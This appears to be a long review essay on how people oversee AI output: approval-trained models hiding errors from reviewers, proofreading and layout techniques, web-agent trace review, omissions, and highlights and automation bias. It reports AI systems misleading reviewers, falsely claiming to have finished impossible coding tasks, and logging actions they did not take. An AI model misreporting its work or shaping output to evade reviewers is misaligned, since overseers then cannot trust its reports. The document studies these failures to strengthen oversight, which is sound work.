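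Wen and colleagues' results therefore concern content as well as wording. The time limit also matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read at a normal pace. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the AI system's own argument. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests instead of training on human ratings. This reward imitated how the students checked programs and matched their judgements nearly as well as the students matched one another, but it probably made those tests unusually easy to exploit.

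### Which errors survive training

The models in both experiments were far weaker than current ones, so the miss rates are now mostly of historical interest. The incentive remains wherever developers train on human approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that such training concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They focus on AI systems that do safety research, where it is hard to measure whether a conclusion is right.

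This could happen even if the model never learns to persuade anyone. Suppose its output contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. They miss 40 of the 100. If training then reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, five obvious errors and 35 subtle ones remain. Reviewers would miss about 25 of those 40, so the miss rate rises from 40% to about 63% even though the number of missed errors falls from 40 to 25. Wen and colleagues found a worse result. Their models made about as many errors as before, and people missed more of them.

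Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For instance, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite recent figures from developers, including a finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Misleading reports therefore still occur, but this figure doesn't measure how many a reviewer would believe.

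Developers could instead train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. They trained a strong model to write both correct solutions that a weaker model could verify and wrong solutions that would fool it, so that the weaker model would get better at verifying. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the deliberately misleading ones. The method therefore doesn't protect people from a model that is trying to deceive them.

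Another option is to reward correctness directly. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way misled people far less often when they were wrong. But both methods need a reliable way to check answers during training. Such a check exists for maths problems and programming exercises, but usually not for judging whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion, which worries Bowkis and colleagues.

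### What prompts people to check

Outside experiments, people first have to decide whether to check an AI answer at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults online in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and household income.

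Respondents described in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing AI results with other sources, such as a search engine or the links the AI provided.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Others checked when the topic was important, when the answer was for work, or when a mistake would embarrass them. People who did not check said that they trusted the system, that the task was trivial, or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

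Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious before checking an answer may not check one whose errors are all hard to spot. Fluent wording makes this more likely. The importance of the task is a better reason to check, because a reader can judge it without noticing an error.

The percentages describe what people chose to mention, so more than 11% may rely on suspicion. They are also self-reported, and people probably like to think of themselves as careful. The survey did not measure whether checking caught any errors. Respondents preferred prompts telling them to double-check to general warnings that AI makes mistakes, but liking a prompt is weak evidence that it changes behaviour. Some asked for more practical help, such as how to check quickly.

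### Techniques borrowed from proofreading

Reading aloud is the traditional proofreading technique with the best evidence. Cushing and Bodner, in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, compared it with silent reading and with a typeface designed to be hard to read. Nebel (2022), in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, describes their second experiment, in which each passage contained one to five grammatical or word-choice errors that spell-checkers tend to miss. People caught far more of these errors when they read aloud than in either of the other conditions, yet afterwards they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally effective. If reviewers can choose their own method, few might therefore choose to read aloud.

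People reading aloud can still correct errors without noticing them. In Healy and Zangara's study, people reading sentences aloud failed to pronounce both copies of a repeated "the" more than 30% of the time. Text-to-speech software avoids this, and the UNC Writing Center's *Reading Aloud* recommends it because an automated voice will not cover up errors. But "bored" and "board" still sound the same, and a wrong revenue figure sounds as plausible as the right one. For AI output, reading aloud might help reviewers notice a missing "not" or a sentence that contradicts the one before, but it will rarely reveal a factual error.

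There is little evidence that changing the typeface helps proofreaders catch errors. A hard-to-read typeface did not help in Cushing and Bodner's experiments, and in another study that Mouthaan and Vitello review, an unfamiliar one made spelling errors harder to detect. The same study suggested that an unfamiliar typeface might protect readers from distracting background speech by making them concentrate. The evidence for larger letters, up to a point, and wider line spacing is more consistent. Both are easy to provide, but they make words easier to see and don't show whether a statement is true.

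Some writing guides recommend reading a text backwards, one sentence at a time. *Why?*, a guide to catching errors, argues that readers who do not get the overall message are less likely to mentally fill in missing words. This fits the theory that readers use context to repair sentences, but it is advice, not a tested result. A drawback for AI output is that reviewers need context to notice that a conclusion does not follow or that two paragraphs contradict each other. Reading backwards may suit a list of separate factual claims, where each sentence should be checked against its source anyway.

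The evidence for making a separate pass for each type of error is also indirect. In Wolfe's tool searches, people missed more targets, especially rare ones, when they had to look for several kinds at once. A reviewer could read an AI-drafted discharge summary once for doses, with the prescription open, and once for omissions, with a checklist. This would give omissions attention they might not get in a single reading. Each pass takes time, though, and reviewers may read less carefully as the text becomes familiar, so the pass for the most dangerous errors should probably come first.

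## Layout: order, position and what is left off the page

Layout is the choice of what to show together, in what order, and what to hide or leave out. An AI-drafted brief might put its conclusions first and its sources in an appendix, or it might put each source beside the claim it supports.

Material may be missing from the page because the layout hides it, for example behind a link to a screenshot, or because the AI system omitted it. A better layout can bring back hidden material, but overseers can't click through to material the system omitted.

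### Missing the second problem

Finding one abnormality in an image can make people less likely to report another, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. Wolfe defines it by comparison with images in which the second abnormality is the only one. If radiologists reported a cracked rib in 80% of X-rays that showed nothing else wrong, but in only 65% of X-rays where they had also reported a tumour, the effect would be a drop of 15 percentage points. Comparing first and second finds within the same X-ray would exaggerate the effect, because people tend to find the easier abnormality first.

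Researchers also have to know how many abnormalities each image contains. One way is to make the images themselves. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) inserted up to two masses or calcium specks into simulated breasts for *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*.

The name "satisfaction of search" dates from the 1960s, when radiologists assumed that people stopped looking once a first find had satisfied them. Nobody tested this for about 30 years, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Berbaum and colleagues then timed radiologists as they read chest X-rays with one abnormality or several. The radiologists took just as long when there were several. If they had stopped at their first find, they should have finished sooner, because it should take less time to find one of two abnormalities than to find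 a single one.

Wolfe concludes that early stopping is not the cause. But total time could hide early stopping, because a radiologist who studies a tumour for an extra ten seconds could spend ten seconds less on the rest of the image and still finish at the usual time. A newer experiment, *Satisfaction of search*, used a task modelled on medical image reading and found that people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early. Stopping early may not have caused those misses, since careless people might both stop early and miss more.

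*Satisfaction of search awareness in trauma radiology* mentions two other explanations. Finding the first problem may use up attention and memory, or people may notice the details they consider important and disregard others. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who stops too early needs a reason to continue, while someone whose memory is overloaded may do better to write down the first problem before looking for more.

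*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a cancerous lump in her right breast. A later CT scan showed another tumour in her left breast, and when doctors looked at the original mammogram again, they saw a sign of it. The article advises radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main finding.

An incidental finding is something important that the reader was not looking for, and people can miss one even when they haven't already found something else. The trauma article describes a patient whose spine CT after a fall also showed a kidney cyst of a type that is cancerous in 40 to 60% of cases. A radiologist noticed it, but could easily have missed it by looking only at the bones. One case doesn't show how often this happens. Most radiologists overlooked the gorilla in a lung scan, which is better evidence that people miss what they are not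 looking for, although radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla. In AI review, someone asked to check the figures in a brief could similarly overlook a confidential name in the same paragraph.

### File order in code review

Most code review tools list the changed files alphabetically, so a file's name determines how soon a reviewer reaches it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomly assigned which bug came first. They did not tell participants about the bugs.

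One bug was in a function that should have given a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but gave no discount to those at level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge double the correct amount for shipping to the United Kingdom.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
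| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When its file came first, 34 people found the discount bug and 22 missed it, compared with 18 and 32 when the file came last. The odds of finding the bug (the number who found it divided by the number who missed it) were therefore 64% lower when its file came last, at 0.56 instead of 1.55. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misreports this as a 64% higher chance of finding bugs in the first file.

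Position made no significant difference for the missing "break". The gap was nine points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the one for the discount bug. The results therefore don't show that position affected the two bugs differently.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that some of the extra misses were search errors. Around three quarters of participants said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

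The experiment also gives a little evidence on satisfaction of search. Half of the 52 people who found the discount bug also found the missing "break", compared with 44% of those who missed the discount bug, so finding one bug apparently did not stop people from finding the other. But careful reviewers are more likely to find both, which could hide the effect, and no participant reviewed a version with only one bug.

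In an earlier experiment that Fregnan and colleagues describe, Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment that pointed out one bug. The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they did not usually look for. It did not make them miss other kinds, although the researchers had expected it to. Seeing one error might also prompt people reviewing AI text to look for others, since the crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment became suspicious of the facts in an answer once they saw that it was irrelevant.

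Evidence from real projects agrees with the file-order experiment but is much weaker. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in position 30. However, only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in that position, and very large pull requests had more later bug fixes anyway. Alphabetical order also groups files by name and folder, so early and late files may contain different kinds of code. More than half of all files count as having a missed bug, so the measure probably includes a lot of ordinary maintenance.

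In the same data, comments seem to be a poor sign of careful checking. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, but files with more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. This may be because difficult files get more comments and also have more bugs.

Some file has to come last, so reordering mostly moves attention from one file to another, which is worthwhile if the riskiest files can go first. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Bagirov and colleagues in which sorting files by the size of the change moved error-prone ones forward. A team with two reviewers could also have them start from opposite ends of the list. This made no difference in English breast screening, but code reviewers, unlike the readers there, do seem to neglect what comes last.

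### Checking a web-browsing agent

The trace of an AI agent can be much longer than a five-file code change. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web for its user. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and had the full trace, with a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

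The figure of ten out of twelve combines the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or correct them, so it is not a miss rate. Other details show the checking failures more clearly. While ordering a pizza, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The cart held only two, but the participant believed the log. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Several complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

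The researchers then designed three shorter summaries, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a written explanation with linked citations. The last listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants used the summaries to judge answers the agent had already produced.

| | Flowchart | Linked citations | Requirements and assumptions |
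|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

Participants caught the most errors with the list, but the comparison is only suggestive. Each design came with different tasks, and only two tasks per design had a wrong answer, so one unusually easy task could explain much of the gap. Participants also took longest with the list and returned to the full trace more often than with the other designs, so they may have caught more errors because they did more checking.

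### When the process looks reasonable

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent with a sensible plan may carry on after a step fails, whereas a colleague would usually notice the failure. In the first study, participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. The agent went to the right site, but in most of the failed attempts it did not scroll down to the appetiser section. A flowchart box labelled "collect recipes" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled.

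Looking at the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had a child. The graph that helped students check maths solutions also showed steps, but it included the quantities and calculations. A flowchart of web actions can show that the agent visited a page but not whether it read the right part.

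Supporting evidence also misled people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Checking an answer this way misses failures on any criterion the participant had not thought of.

For the final study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took people to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts below come from combining the published averages.

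| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

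People recognised wrong answers faster with the new interface (g = −0.65, in standard deviations), but their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). They caught 13 of 24 errors either way, and the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer sound answers.

More worryingly, when participants missed an error, they were considerably more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

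Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. They wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, ticking a requirement whenever the trace showed it as met, even if the agent had not met it. The interface therefore made the agent's account easier to navigate without testing whether it was true. A tick would be better evidence if it came from an independent check of the website.

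### Omissions

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) argues that people cannot find omissions by reviewing a document. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI draft cites, but if the draft leaves out the case that should decide the dispute, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". In Williams's view, the lawyer can find the missing case only by redoing the research.

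Biro's experiment with AI-drafted patient messages seems to contradict this. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four planted errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

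PcMED Project reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. If two of the errors were factual and two were omissions, each catch rate is based on only 40 judgements, and the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The result also depends on which errors the researchers chose. A misspelled medicine is easy to overlook, and physicians might have caught a more glaring false statement much more often than either omission.

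The physicians could also see the patient's message. Someone who reads about a seriously ill child has reason to expect the reply to advise urgent care, and can notice when it doesn't. The lawyer in Williams's example has no such clue unless they already know the missing case. Williams is right that the draft gives no clue to the omission, but goes too far in ruling out review altogether, because the source or the reviewer's own knowledge can provide one. Most of Biro's physicians missed the omissions even though they had both.

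### Giving the reviewer something to check

A checklist can make an omission visible, because the reviewer looks for a particular item and does not find it. Fox and colleagues tested this idea on AI reviewers. They took clinical notes that recorded the important facts from a consultation, removed one fact from each, and asked AI models to compare the notes with a transcript. The d′ values below come from applying the usual formula to their results.

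| What the AI reviewer did | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked that the transcript supported the note | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Also looked for anything important that was missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 |
| Listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one, in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |
| Did the same in separate stages | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |

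Telling the AI reviewer to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Listing the facts first made it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones, though it still missed more than 60% of the omissions. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the reviewers in the first two rows had to answer without extended reasoning.

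Fox and colleagues cite Biro's results as a sign that human reviewers do not share this weakness with omissions. The experiment did not test whether the same remedy helps people, but it could, because "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" is an easier question than "Is anything missing?"

The list has to come from the source, because a list made from the draft would leave out the same facts the draft does. The consultations averaged about 25 to 33 important facts each, depending on the set, so at ten seconds per fact, a physician would take four to five and a half minutes to check one note. This partly supports Williams, since finding the important facts in a consultation is much of the work of writing the note.

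Software can draw up the list, but the overseer again can't see any fact it leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this on consultations they had written themselves, and the software recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had listed. Real consultations are messier, so software will probably miss a somewhat larger share of the facts in them.

Repetition within a document can also make omissions harder to catch. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues removed one full statement of a fact but left another elsewhere, both list-based methods failed. In one note, the examination section read as normal, although the conclusion still mentioned the abnormal finding. A human reviewer with a checklist could easily make the same mistake by ticking off the finding as soon as it appeared anywhere. If a fact matters in a particular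 place, the checklist should specify where it must appear.

Checklists work best for things that somebody can anticipate, but an agent also makes choices that nobody thought to specify. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and only two of the twelve participants noticed. A line reading "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would let a family from Seattle see the problem immediately, even without knowing that residency affected the price.

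Participants in the later studies liked seeing assumptions listed, and some used them to find errors. One also valued being told what the agent had failed to find, because the other designs made the agent look more certain than it was. The final interface therefore marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown. But the list of assumptions can also be incomplete, and two participants became suspicious when it was very short.

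### Claims and sources side by side

PaperTrail, an interface for questioning an AI system about scientific papers, puts claims beside their sources and tries to show what an answer leaves out. It breaks the AI's answers and the papers into claims and matches them. Teal cards show claims from the papers that appear in the answer, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer omits. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

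*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared its interface with an ordinary display in which clicking on a sentence brought up the matching passage from the source paper. The 26 participants, all researchers and engineers at NASA, each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one with each interface. One text compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism.

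| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust, but participants did not edit the drafts more than they did with ordinary links. They also found it less usable, and one described it as cluttered on a laptop screen. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, which the system's slow responses made worse. People who become suspicious of a draft but have no time to check it may submit it despite their doubts.

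The study measured editing by the number of words changed, so correcting a crucial figure counted for less than rewriting a harmless sentence. Participants might have made better edits with PaperTrail without changing more words, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught.

The position of the information may also have limited its effect. PaperTrail attached its claims and sources to the answers in a chat panel, while the draft that participants had to correct was in a separate editor. When a red card showed that an answer had left something out, participants still had to check the draft for the same gap. Putting the cards beside the draft's sentences would remove that step, though it could add to the clutter.

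The four papers were 11 to 16 pages long, so a 300-word comparison has to leave out nearly everything in them. If every omission gets a red card and most are harmless, people may learn to ignore the cards, including the few that matter. A shorter list, restricted to omissions that would change the conclusion, might be more useful, but somebody would have to decide which omissions those are. PaperTrail's software can also miss claims when it extracts them from a paper. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, it recovered 62% and 88% of them.

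## Highlights, labels and explanations added by a machine

Software can add marks to the material a person checks, such as a box around part of an X-ray, a highlight on a doubtful sentence, a confidence score or a written explanation. PaperTrail's red cards and the green ticks in the web agent's trace were examples. A mark draws the reviewer's attention to some places and away from others, which can make errors in unmarked places harder to catch.

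Suppose a detector marks 90 of the 100 errors in a queue, and two reviewers each catch 80% of the marked ones. The first reviewer still searches the unmarked text and catches 5 of the 10 errors there. The second mostly relies on the detector and catches 2 of those 10.

| | Searches unmarked text | Relies on the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors caught | 72 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Unmarked errors caught | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
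| Total caught | 77% | 74% |

The totals are only three points apart, but the reviewer who relies on the marks misses 80% of unmarked errors, while the other misses 50%. As with sorting by risk, the errors the software leaves unmarked are often of the same kind. Software that compares figures with their sources will mark wrong figures but not missing allergy warnings. If all ten unmarked errors are missing warnings, the reviewer who relies on the marks misses eight of them.

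A detector can raise the total share of errors caught while making this problem worse. Suppose the second reviewer caught half of every kind of error before getting the detector. With it, the reviewer catches 74% of all errors but only 20% of missing warnings.

### Boxes on mammograms

Radiologists in several countries use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2017, Kunar, Watson and colleagues tested the effect of such marks in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Volunteers who were not radiologists searched real mammograms to which the researchers had added tumours.

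In the main conditions, 2% of the images contained a cancer. A red box surrounded 60% of the cancers. Another 20% were in images with a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% were in images without a box. About a quarter of the healthy images had a box. Participants knew that the boxes would usually be right but could be wrong.

One group of 24 looked for a single known tumour. Another 24 had a harder task, looking for any of four cancerous and four benign masses. Two further groups did the same searches without boxes.

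| | One known tumour | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed, box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed, no box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Cancers missed by the group without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| False alarms, image with a box | 2.8% | 47.0% |
| False alarms, image without a box | 2.0% | 32.2% |
| False alarms in the group without boxes | 0.2% | 13.1% |

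Correct boxes reduced misses in both searches. In the harder search, wrong boxes increased misses and false alarms compared with images that had no box. In the easier search, people did worst when the software had marked nothing. They missed 26% of the cancers in those images, compared with 10% in the group that never saw boxes.

The prevalence effect may explain part of this. In the easier search, 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without, so people had good reason to expect few cancers in images without a box. When half of all images contained a cancer, they missed fewer than 2% of the cancers in images without a box.

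In the easier search, the overall miss rate was 11.5% with boxes, slightly worse than the 10.2% without them, when each case is weighted by how often it occurred. In the harder search, boxes cut the overall miss rate from 20% to about 10%, but false alarms rose from 13% to 36% of healthy images. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and the group with boxes in the harder search seems to have been unusually willing to flag images. Another group used the same boxes when half of the images contained masses, and raised false alarms on 11% of healthy images with a box and 7% of those without.

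A misplaced box also affected how people judged the tumours they found. In the harder search, they correctly identified 74% of the cancers they reported in images without a box, but only 60% of those they reported outside a misplaced one. Kunar and colleagues suggest people may have assumed that anything outside the box was benign. If so, a reviewer can see an error and still dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

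### How marks change where people look

In 2012, Drew and colleagues measured how marks from a simulated computer-aided detection (CAD) system affected people searching for a T among Ls. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, participants examined less of the image when it had marks, spending much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest. The marks improved detection of marked targets about as much as they reduced detection of unmarked ones, so they had no net benefit, even though the researchers had designed the system to perform like a good commercial one. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* quotes their conclusion that such marks can "engender a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search".

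Marks can widen a reader's search as well as narrow it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box was correctly placed, the radiologists looked at the tumour or nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without boxes. They then spent longer on the whole image and looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs. In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite, by contrast, readers with AI support looked longer at the suspicious areas but covered less of the breast.

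The wider search is not strong evidence that boxes are safe. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes before reading them without, so they may have taken longer with boxes because the task was new. The eye-tracking analysis also left out the X-rays where the software had missed something, including 12 that had an abnormality but no boxes at all.

| Radiologist | Correct without boxes | Correct when using the software |
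|---|---|---|
| First | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Second | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Third | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The second radiologist also did much worse on 12 healthy X-rays with a wrong box, getting two right instead of seven. This radiologist was the fastest of the three and gave the answer the boxes suggested in almost 95% of cases. The other two followed the boxes less often and improved slightly on the unmarked abnormalities. Three people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but a team's average could easily hide one reviewer who has nearly stopped searching independently.

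Changing when marks appear might help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* says that the United States Food and Drug Administration requires readers to examine a medical image without help before they use computer-aided detection. Another option is to hide each mark until the reader asks about that spot. The same paper says that earlier results favour this approach when cancers are rare, but that the direct comparisons used sets of images in which cancers were common.

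### Wrong advice from a trusted system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may be looking at that evidence, whereas a complacent reviewer may never see it.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

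| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. A fairer comparison would use the same mammograms with no suggestion. A good commercial product would make fewer wrong suggestions, which could lead radiologists to check its suggestions less carefully.

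*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could cause pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, to make clinically important errors, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

Other evidence suggests that experts give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions less weight than they deserved and treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of disease are 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction alone would change even odds to 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1 if the two judgements use separate evidence, but stay close to 4 to 1 if both rest on the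 same shadow in the image.

These findings can both be true. A radiologist may give AI too little weight in general and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong, because they cannot tell which cases those are. Urging people to trust AI less would then lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. A better display would help them tell good advice from bad, raising d′ rather than only shifting their criterion for accepting advice.

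### Highlights on doubtful sentences

Software can also mark text that an AI system may have made up, often called a hallucination. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail these marks should give. Twelve people read AI answers to questions about fictional company documents, and they could also open the documents. Most answers contained a planted claim that contradicted the documents, one that the documents did not support, or both. Participants had up to five minutes to read each answer and complete a three-question quiz about the documents, with the answer still on screen. The experiment had 960 trials, one for each answer a participant read.

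| Display | Average quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Two colours plus written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting significantly improved accuracy. Adding a second colour or explanations made no clear further difference, although 12 people are too few to rule one out. Participants nevertheless ranked the more detailed displays as more useful, and the display with explanations as the most useful.

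Explanations may have replaced some checking. Participants opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours and nine times when they also had explanations. The evidence for this difference was weak, and opening a document does not show that anyone read it. Some participants wrote that the explanations saved effort or let them answer immediately. The possibility that explanations reduce checking is still a reason not to choose a display by asking users which one they like.

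Quiz accuracy measures how well people learned what the documents said, not how many errors they caught. The detector was also unusually accurate. It highlighted all 104 planted faults, though it gave two the wrong type, and wrongly highlighted only 19 of 501 sound sentences. Because it missed no faults, the main experiment could not show what happens to errors that the software misses.

Kamei and colleagues explored that problem by reversing the labels on 10 of 20 further answers. Accuracy was 90.0% with the right labels and 78.6% with the wrong ones, close to the 78.1% without highlights. This suggests that wrong labels removed the benefit. But everyone did this part last, and the answers with wrong labels may have been harder.

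### Highlights that show support

Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer. In highlighted chain of thought, or HoT, an AI model colours the key facts in a question and the phrases in its reasoning that use them. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps people check the reasoning by asking 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same text without them.

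| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The highlights helped when the AI model was right but not when it was wrong. Most clearly, students became less willing to reject an answer. They also seem to have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the results varied a lot between students. d′ and c were calculated from the average rates using the usual formulas.

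Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because AI answers are usually correct. With these rates, that is true as long as fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the highlights would raise overall accuracy by reducing false alarms from about 201 to 147, but reviewers would miss about 23 errors instead of about 14. That may be acceptable for homework help, but it would be a bad trade-off for prescriptions.

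Both kinds of highlight direct attention, but only a highlight on a doubtful claim gives the reader a reason to check it. A highlight linking a step to a fact makes the step look already checked, even though the link shows only that the model used the fact. The model could still have multiplied two correctly highlighted numbers that it should have added.

### Evidence, verdicts and confidence scores

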